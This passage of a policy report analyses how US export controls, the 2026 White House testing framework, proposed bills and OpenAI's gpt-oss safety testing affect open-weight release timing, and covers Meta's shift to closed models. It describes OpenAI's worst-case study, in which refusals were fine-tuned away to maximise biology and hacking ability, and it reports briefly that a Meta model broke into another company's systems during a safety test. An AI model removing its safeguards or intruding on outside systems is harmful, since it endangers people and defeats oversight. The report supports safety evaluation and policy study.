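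Commerce wrote the exclusion and could narrow it. It did so in 2020 for certain computer files used to make guns, which remain controlled even after someone posts them online. The phrase "for now" in the AI Diffusion Rule also suggests that the bureau saw the exemption for open weights as a choice. Mayer Brown mentions that Commerce could also list models with particular technical features under 0Y521, a temporary category for newly controlled items. Developers would then at least know in advance which models needed a licence. Sanctions law would be a worse basis, because Congress has barred the president from using it to restrict "informational materials". Harvard Law Review notes that the export regulations have no such bar.

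The Constitution could still prevent a licence requirement. In the 1990s, the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. He sued, and a district court held that the source code was speech, according to Lawfare. A requirement to get permission before speaking is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. An appeals court panel agreed with Bernstein in 1999, but the full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling.

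Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website, won a narrower victory in 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts must consider what the code does, and that the government may regulate that function for a sufficiently important reason. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met that test.

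Critics of SB 1047 argued that weights deserve the same protection as code. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls this argument quite weak. Weights do differ from code in an important way, since no one can read the hundreds of billions of numbers that a training run produced as a programmer can read Snuffle to learn how it works. People download weights mostly to run them, though researchers also study them to understand models, and a developer may publish them partly to share a method. Another Lawfare article warns that American free-speech law could defeat AI rules whose drafters pay too little attention to exactly what they regulate. A court following *Junger* could grant weights some protection and still uphold a narrow licence for a model with proven ability to help with weapons, but it would have more trouble upholding a secret letter that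 gave no technical reasons.

Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible, because a court could strike down a system without them in the first lawsuit. The Supreme Court set out the classic protections in a 1965 case on film censorship: the censor must decide quickly, must go to court to stop a film, and must prove that the law does not protect it. A short deadline for decisions on weights would also limit how long a pending application could delay a release.

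### What a licence would do to release dates

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For an American developer, the obvious chokepoint is the period between training and upload, when one company holds every copy. The United States has no similar control over a Chinese developer's finished files. It could press Hugging Face, an American company, to remove Chinese models, but their developers could post the files on Chinese sites. American leverage over Chinese developers comes earlier, through chips and rented computing.

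The length of any delay would depend on where the government set the threshold and how it judged applications. A licence requirement at 10^26 operations, the level in the AI Diffusion Rule, would not have delayed any open-weight model known by October 2026. A threshold of 10^25 would cover far more models, possibly including some American ones.

Export regulations generally give officials up to 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president, though time spent waiting for information can be excluded. A developer could prepare its paperwork during training, but officials would probably want test results from the finished model. If a 90-day review began only then, the frontier would rise by about 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index during the review. Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind on Raschka's measure, would have been 265 days behind at release.

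For a developer seeking a license to publish model weights, refusal is a bigger risk than delay. Officials can approve the export of a closed model's weights to Japan and refuse it to China. Publishing sends the weights to every country at once, so officials would have to judge the application by the least trusted recipient. Under the AI Diffusion Rule's review policy, such an application would have faced a presumption of denial. Extending the rule to open weights without changing that policy would have amounted to a ban on publishing the weights of models above the rule's compute threshold.

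A developer of an open-weight model could not easily negotiate an end to the restrictions by adding safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It would have to remove the dangerous ability from the weights, keep the model closed, or persuade officials that equally capable models were already public. American developers could often make that argument, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. But a company that expected a long review or a refusal might decide before training to sell access instead, and the public would never learn that it had given up an open release.

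## American pre-release testing and its exemption for open models

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. This is a milder check than the Commerce Department used ten days later, when it took Fable 5 offline. In August, officials reportedly told companies that the programme would exclude open-weight models, the only kind that developers can't withdraw after release.

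### What the order set up

The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, makes that decision after consulting other officials. Because the threshold depends on ability, it can cover an efficiently trained model that a compute threshold would miss. But because the threshold is classified, a developer can't work out in advance whether its model will meet it and has to ask the government. With a compute threshold, the developer can make a rough estimate using the formula 6ND.

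In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework for early access. A developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners use the model to make critical infrastructure more secure before everyone else gets it.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the partners had it two weeks before the public, the launch could come 44 days after the government first got access. The actual delay could be much shorter, since the developer can keep testing and tuning the model in the meantime.

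A draft from May would have allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider adding the 30 days to their release schedules. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already signed agreements for government testing by early May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

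The order does not authorise mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. This protects open weights from mandatory review under the order, but it does not limit the government's powers under other laws, such as the one the Commerce Department used against Fable 5.

### What the companies learned in August

On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the framework on time, but would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Officials went through it with companies the next day. The White House still had not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). What the public knows about who is covered therefore comes from press accounts, based mostly on anonymous sources.

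The Wall Street Journal first reported the exemption in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). According to the article, the framework applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. It would probably cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part. Ramkumar's sources expected that companies and officials could disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. Three people separately told POLITICO that open-weight models were exempt (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

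Officials at the meeting also said that Chinese open-weight models would not face the tests, according to a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. If the Journal's description is complete, foreign closed models are outside the framework too, including the Qwen model that Alibaba presented without publishing its weights. It was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner and get early access to American models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

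Exempt open-weight models could face review later if their abilities reach a breakthrough, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports. No public document defines what counts as a breakthrough. The June order does not mention open weights, so the administration could probably end the exemption by rewriting the framework, without issuing a new order or telling the public.

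Outsiders may also have less evidence to judge when an open-weight model has become that capable. In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### The case for the exemption

The administration has not published its reasons, but Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has given some idea of them. The day after the meeting became news, The Straits Times quoted him as saying that open-source AI has a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support American versions of it. He also argued that formal regulation would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours.

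Competition with China is the main argument for helping American open-weight developers. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report from November on why American companies use Chinese models. In August, 60 per cent of the American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

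A test that delayed American open-weight models but not Chinese ones would give these customers another reason to buy from China, which is a good argument against testing only American models. It is weaker evidence that a month's delay would drive many customers away, because the three companies in the congressional report said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and a large price advantage will usually last longer than a month.

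The exemption also spares small developers a secret review. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics worry the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that companies that officials did not brief could find it hard to decide whether to take part. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that the test criteria and the trusted partners' identities are not public.

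The exemption depends on how a developer releases its model, whatever the developer's size. It doesn't help a small company that sells access to a closed model, but it does help Nvidia, a very large one. Axios reports that Nvidia staff attended the August meetings and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick the week before. Huang has long argued for open models, so lobbying is a plausible influence, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

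### The case against it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants compulsory government reviews of both open and closed models. His company would benefit if its open competitors also had to wait, but there is a good safety argument for his proposal. The order is meant to give defenders time with a dangerous model before attackers can use it. Defenders need that time most with open models, because published weights can't be withdrawn, but the framework doesn't provide any for those models.

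Z.ai gave security partners two weeks of access to GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights. The White House framework, as reporters describe it, does not call for American open-weight developers to do the same.

Jay Clayton, who leads the AI task force that Trump created in October, has also warned that open-source models can be used for "nefarious" purposes once they are released, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. He did not propose ending the exemption in those remarks.

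In *CyberDualEval*, open-weight models completed far more of the risky tasks than most closed models did with their safeguards on. An open-weight model some months behind the frontier can therefore be more useful to a criminal than the closed model the government tested. This weakens the argument that the exemption is justified because open-weight models are not yet as capable as the best closed ones, a difference that Dahlkamp and colleagues also mention.

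### Did closed models lose time?

The best-documented delay under the new policy happened before the voluntary framework existed. According to Ramkumar, OpenAI held back its latest class of tools while the administration was finishing the rules. No one had yet used the framework's 30 days, so government testing under it can't have caused the delay. More likely, OpenAI waited to learn what the government expected before launching.

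The 19-day suspension of Fable 5 helps explain why a voluntary review can still affect release dates. A company that has seen the government shut down a competitor's model within hours has good reason to cooperate, and industry executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards. The suspension is a poor example of a testing delay, however, because Commerce used export law and the model was already on sale.

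### Whether open models gain time

If testing delayed every covered closed model by the full 30 days and did not delay open-weight models, it would cut a four-month release lag by about a quarter. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, the closed frontier rises by a little over one point in 30 days, compared with an average gap of 8 points in early 2026.

If testing delayed closed models, open-weight developers would look faster because their lag would shrink, but they wouldn't release any model sooner. The lag might shrink less if open-weight developers train on closed models' answers, as the White House has accused Moonshot of doing, because they would have to wait for the closed models too.

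It would be easy to give the exemption too much credit for Moonshot's shorter lag. On Raschka's measure, the lag fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a difference almost exactly as long as the government's 30-day window. But the lag had reached 93 days by 3 December, so the closed model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched must have come out around 1 September. A full review that began at the White House meeting on 4 August would have ended on 3 September. Earlier voluntary testing could have delayed that closed model, but a full review under the new framework could have done so only if it started before the meeting.

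The exemption speeds up an open-weight model's release only if the government would otherwise have tested the model. It has probably not done so in the United States so far. The framework covers models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was nearly six months behind the closed frontier in general ability, so it would probably not have been tested even without the exemption. Chinese developers could have declined the test because it is voluntary.

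No developer appears to have said publicly that it opened a model's weights, or changed a release date, because of the exemption. The exemption would create a real incentive to publish weights if an American company trained a model with leading hacking skills, because publishing would avoid the federal review that selling access would bring. Even then, the month saved by avoiding review would seldom make up for the revenue a company gives up by publishing its best model.

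### Proposals for compulsory tests

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would remove that choice. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day (*Proposed AI and cybersecurity legislation*, 2025). It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to submit any model above a compute threshold to the programme before putting it on the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

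Because the duty depends on training compute, a developer could not avoid it by publishing the weights. In practice, the tests might still apply mostly to closed models. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the level used in the state laws, the bill would not have covered any Chinese model known by October 2026. A test of hacking ability could cover such models, but a Chinese company could upload its weights from China without submitting them for testing. Compulsory testing would therefore delay American open-weight releases much more reliably than Chinese ones.

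Some of Trump's allies are also pressing for compulsory review. A group of 62 conservative leaders and academics asked the White House to require testing and government approval of "frontier AI systems" before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That term does not distinguish between open and closed models.

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, Reuters reported. Such rules would keep the exemption for open-weight models if they followed the August framework, but would end it if they followed the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. OpenAI has interests on both sides, because it sells closed models and has published the weights of gpt-oss.

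Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested an independent regulator, modelled on the body through which American brokers police themselves, that would give companies a significant say over safety reviews. If closed developers dominated it, they could help write the tests for their open competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned about companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

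Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). The bill includes independent evaluation of frontier models. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has since been rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her reported changes would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models, but they do not appear to single out open weights. Whether the bill would delay releases depends on whether an evaluation would have to be finished before publication.

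Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and some outside groups want them to go further. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. For an open-weight model, officials would have to use this power before the weights are uploaded. Members will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

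The Manhattan Institute proposes a reward instead of a general duty. Closed developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can work together on security, and the institute would limit it to those that agree to the regular, independently evaluated open releases it wants. Each model would have to pass a test that the White House framework does not require, but the regular releases could still include weights that these companies would otherwise never publish.

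### What Meta and Nvidia agreed to

Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, accepted some oversight under a different agreement when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, along with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. The one-page accord is voluntary, but Trump called it "morally binding" and its measures could later become law, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*.

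The companies that signed, which did not include Amazon, promised to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks during training and deployment, and to prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor assesses them, and a board committee oversees both (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)).

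At a meeting on 3 December, the White House and the companies set dates. By the end of December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

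These dates apply to Meta and Nvidia as they do to companies that publish nothing. The controls are best suited to training and internal testing. They are relevant to Meta, for example, because it disclosed in August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test, Nolan reports. The controls can do little about copies that other people run.

The published commitments do not require a company to wait for its auditor's report before releasing weights. An auditor who found serious faults could still persuade a board to postpone a release. The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors, so audits are unlikely to have delayed any open-weight model in 2026.

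## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the time taken by safety tests

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, to run safety tests that no law required. Because OpenAI had announced a launch date and later published a long account of the tests, there is unusually good evidence of how much time they took.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger of the model's two versions took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at that precision the run took no more than about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the EU's threshold for compulsory safety evaluations, and California had not yet passed SB 53.

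### From promise to download

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised an open model on 31 March 2025, according to ASCII.jp (2025). The company planned to release it before the end of June (The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*). On 10 June, Altman moved the release to later in the summer. He said the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed a bit longer (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model*, 2025). BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* points out that he never explained what it was.

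On Friday 11 July, Sam Altman postponed the model again. He said OpenAI had planned to launch it the following week but needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He gave no new date. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research, as saying "This one can't be deprecated." He meant that OpenAI could not retire the model once people had the weights. The company published the weights on 5 August.

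The model was 36 days late, measured from the end of June. The June postponement, which OpenAI attributed to research, accounts for the first 14 to 18 days, depending on which day of the next planned launch week OpenAI meant. The July postponement, which OpenAI attributed to safety testing, accounts for the other 18 to 22 days, which is about three weeks and a little over half the total.

OpenAI's documents support this explanation. Moonshot published Kimi K2 on 11 July, the day Altman announced the second delay, and Alibaba published Qwen 3 Thinking two weeks later. OpenAI added both to its biology comparisons partway through the work, so it was still testing in late July. The delay also pushed the release past 2 August, and OpenAI lost the two extra years that European law gave to models already on the market. If OpenAI had only wanted to look careful, it could have kept those two years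 by ending the delay a few days earlier.

However, testing may not explain all three weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* attributes the delays to "additional safety testing and refinement", and OpenAI tested a nearly final version of the model, so it was still doing some tuning. Kimi K2 also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to improve its model before launch. Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, treated the delay as a sign of how hard it was for OpenAI to keep pace with Chinese open developers. But waiting also gave those developers more time, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI spent the weeks trying to catch up.

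### Why tests of a closed model do not carry over

OpenAI judges dangerous abilities under its *Preparedness Framework*, which it revised in April 2025. The framework covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases the risk of such harm through existing routes. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The Decoder reports that a model at this level needs safeguards before OpenAI can deploy it, and that a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

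OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed model, as having High capability in biology but still launched it in July 2025, the same month it postponed gpt-oss. OpenAI could run safeguards for ChatGPT Agent on its own servers. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets none of those safeguards and can train away its refusals, so testing a model together with its safeguards reveals little about the model that person will have.

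One of OpenAI's biology tests asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20 per cent. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI released scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI also made a private version that no longer refused and was as capable in biology as OpenAI could make it, and that version scored higher than the experts. If OpenAI had tested only the version it planned to publish, it would have measured the model's willingness to answer rather than its ability.

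*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harm from how often the released model refused unsafe prompts.

### The worst-case study

Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, tried to estimate the most harm a capable attacker could do with gpt-oss. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They then altered gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking. OpenAI has not released these altered versions.

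They asked whether these versions reached the High level and whether publishing gpt-oss would advance what open models could do. For the first question, they mainly compared the versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. For the second, they compared them with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open models |
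|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

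SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models but would not significantly advance them.

The hacking results were less worrying. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and neither model could break into any of five simulated computer networks without hints. Extra training in hacking hardly helped, because the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. This part of the study was soon out of date, because by mid-2026 AISI was finding open-weight models that could complete long parts of a simulated attack.

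The study's results were also discouraging for data filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology text from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. It had not made those cuts for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, yet the two did about equally well in biology once neither refused. O'Brien and colleagues got much better results with a stricter filter, though on far smaller models. Halving the material may leave enough of it to learn from.

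### What outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked three outside parties to check its methods: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They received an early draft of the study, details of the data and tests, and a one-hour session with its authors. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

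Some of these changes affected the evidence. An earlier version of the test on published laboratory procedures had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran every model again. This test was especially important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert standard (METR, 2025). OpenAI also added the test on unpublished procedures, which used 52 procedures that scientists had written up from their own laboratory work and whose answers the models could not have seen online. Every model scored below 36.4 per cent, the level OpenAI had taken from its stronger experts.

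OpenAI also updated an old virology test, stated what resources it assumed an attacker would have, and separated wrong answers from refusals in its results. It declined a proposal to measure how far an open model could fill in where closed models refuse. It said closed models seldom refused the harmless stand-in questions used in most of its tests, so the comparison would reveal little. That was fair for those questions, but *CyberDualEval* later found a large gap of this kind on risky hacking tasks.

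METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and it considered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. It therefore could not have recommended a six-month experiment, however useful. The reviewers improved the tests, but nothing in the published record suggests that they changed OpenAI's decision about the release.

### Objections to the result

A comparison with existing open models becomes easier to pass as those models improve. This happened during the gpt-oss tests, although gpt-oss itself became no safer. When SecureBio did its work, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the strongest open model available, and the altered gpt-oss generally beat it. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI cited their scores as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field.

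The marginal risk of a single release does fall when an attacker could download Kimi K2 instead, but small increases in risk can add up over a long series of releases. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk, which is the purpose of their comparison with o3 and the High level. That comparison matters more now than in 2025, because a developer that used Kimi K3.1 Pro as its baseline could justify publishing a model far stronger than o3.

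The absolute check has its own weakness, because OpenAI has not published what score counts as High. When METR asked for clear criteria and a justification of them, OpenAI first answered that it decides holistically, based on test results, likely threats and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the altered gpt-oss fell below the High level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework, similarly finds it very unclear how much assurance OpenAI's safeguards against misuse must provide.

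OpenAI also altered only its own model. It tested the Chinese models as published, without the web browsing that its altered model had, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This error is on the side of caution, because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

The estimate of gpt-oss's own worst case could be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and used fairly simple tools. METR adds that the study's assumptions left out some better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate purposes and then publishes the result for others to build on. Methods of getting more out of a model also improve after its release, and OpenAI could not reverse its decision to release gpt-oss.

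METR's independence is also open to question, because it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. It removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked for a review of methods because few organisations outside the major AI companies could repeat such large experiments. This is a good practical reason, but the central results still rest on runs that OpenAI designed and carried out itself.

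### Weeks of testing and months of lag

Developers and evaluators rarely publish how long outside evaluations take. OpenAI describes the gpt-oss review only as a "multi-week process". The 14 business days (18 to 20 calendar days) limited the changes METR could propose, and OpenAI did not say when they began. SecureBio had finished its tests before Kimi K2 came out on 11 July, so its work can't have filled the three weeks that followed.

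The other periods in the table come from cases described earlier. The table compares each period with Epoch AI's average release lag of four months and with the frontier's rise of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index.

| Period | Days | Share of a four-month lag, per cent | Rise of the frontier meanwhile, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai holds back the weights of GLM-5.3 | 14 | 11 | 0.5 |
| Time allowed for changes to the gpt-oss tests | 18–20 | 15–16 | 0.7–0.8 |
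| OpenAI's July postponement of gpt-oss | 18–22 | 15–18 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Mistral Large 4, from preview to weights | 23 | 19 | 0.9 |
| Longest government access under the White House framework | 30 | 25 | 1.2 |

None of these periods measures testing alone. For example, Mistral kept training its model during the 23 days, and the government may use less than its 30 days. But the periods are similar in length, and small compared with the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models in early 2026. Three weeks is more noticeable for a single release. OpenAI says gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, a closed model it had released on 16 April 2025. A launch in the planned week would have come 89 to 93 days after o4-mini. The actual launch came after 111 days, so the July postponement made that lag about a fifth to a quarter longer.

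The delay was also shorter than the testing. OpenAI had already tried its method on o4-mini and shown reviewers the results, so much of the work took place before or during the final stages of gpt-oss's development. Only the work that OpenAI had not finished by mid-July delayed the release. A developer that has its method ready and books reviewers early could lose less time. Finding a serious problem could cause a much longer delay, but gpt-oss provides no evidence about that because it passed.

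Even a recent outside evaluation of a closed model can't always replace safety testing for an open-weight release. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, didn't cover misuse or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which are the risks that make published weights worrying.

### OpenAI's open-weight policy since gpt-oss

OpenAI followed gpt-oss in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models based on the same two versions and meant to sort harmful content from harmless. It does not appear to have published a stronger general-purpose open-weight model since. OpenAI's release list for late September to early November 2026 includes GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, but no open-weight model. In July, Fortune (2026) described the company as offering open alternatives while concentrating on closed systems that can recoup their development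 costs.

OpenAI's public position is mixed. In its policy case for open weights, it argued that countries and companies that adopt American models are choosing an American ecosystem, and that open models strengthen American influence. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 22 July 2026) reported that OpenAI shared a position with Anthropic against open-model advocates. Two days later, Microsoft and other companies published a letter defending open weights, which OpenAI later signed (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The letter warned against "premature restrictions" (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*). A company can oppose new laws and still want closer scrutiny of open models, particularly when most of the leading ones belong to its competitors.

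OpenAI's thresholds leave some room for a stronger open release, but probably not much. The company could publish a model if even an altered version stayed below the High threshold. METR describes o3 as close to that level in biology, and the altered gpt-oss already did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. A successor could be much better at mathematics or office work without reaching High, provided that its biology capability did not improve too. Wallace and colleagues thought it possible that even small open models would reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

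In hacking, gpt-oss was much further below OpenAI's High threshold, but OpenAI's best models have since passed it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, places GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the level above High, because with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Under its framework, OpenAI could not publish Astra's weights without safeguards that still worked after outsiders modified the model, and no one has demonstrated such safeguards for hacking. A smaller model with weaker hacking skills could still qualify for release.

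The framework may offer a way around this. The Decoder reports that OpenAI can adjust its requirements, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI decided that a Chinese open-weight model had reached the High level, it could argue that releasing another would add little risk. The absolute standard would then have the same weakness as relative comparisons. There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause for an open release.

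The rules may also change. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 30 November, the company proposed that developers be required to show sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, and that the first test focus on whether people can still monitor the model (Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026)). If OpenAI applied that standard to an open-weight model, it would have to explain who monitors the model once the weights are on other people's machines.

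## Meta's move from open to closed frontier models

From 2023 to 2025, Meta was the largest Western publisher of near-frontier model weights. It let anyone download its Llama models, including the best ones it had ready. In April 2026 it launched a better model, Muse Spark, but did not release the weights. No law prohibited Meta from publishing them, so the decision is a test of how well business motives alone can explain why a company withholds weights.

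### From Llama to Muse

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained why the company published weights in an essay that accompanied Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He wrote that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed technology the way its apps depend on Apple's phones. He expected outside developers to improve Llama and build tools for it that Meta could use. He also argued that competition was so strong that Meta would give up little of a lead by giving away one model, and that publishing models did not undercut Meta's revenue because the company did not make its money by selling access to them. In April 2024, he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would not publish a model if its abilities made release irresponsible.

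In April 2025, Meta published two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. It also previewed Behemoth, a far larger model meant to teach its other models, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters. If Meta trained it on 30 trillion tokens, roughly the amount it reported for Llama 4, the formula 6ND (six times active parameters times training tokens) gives about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, over a third more than Llama 3.1 405B. In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth enough to justify a release. Meta never published the model.

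Meta then rebuilt its AI work around a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang. In July 2025, The New York Times reported that the division's leaders had discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model. At the end of the month, Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might publish less. Zuckerberg's wording is close to the exception he had made in 2024, so the Times report is better evidence of a change of plan than his statement.

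Muse Spark followed on 8 April 2026. It powered Meta's AI assistant, and only selected users could access it through an API. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made it even more proprietary than the closed models Meta's competitors sold. Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include open models in future, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

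The first of these was Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta published on 10 August. The company also promised to publish the weights of its larger Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported. In an essay released the same day, Zuckerberg complained that American developers face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones. He wanted the United States to protect distillation and remove other hurdles for American open models, but opposed restricting access to foreign ones.

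### What Muse Glimmer gives up

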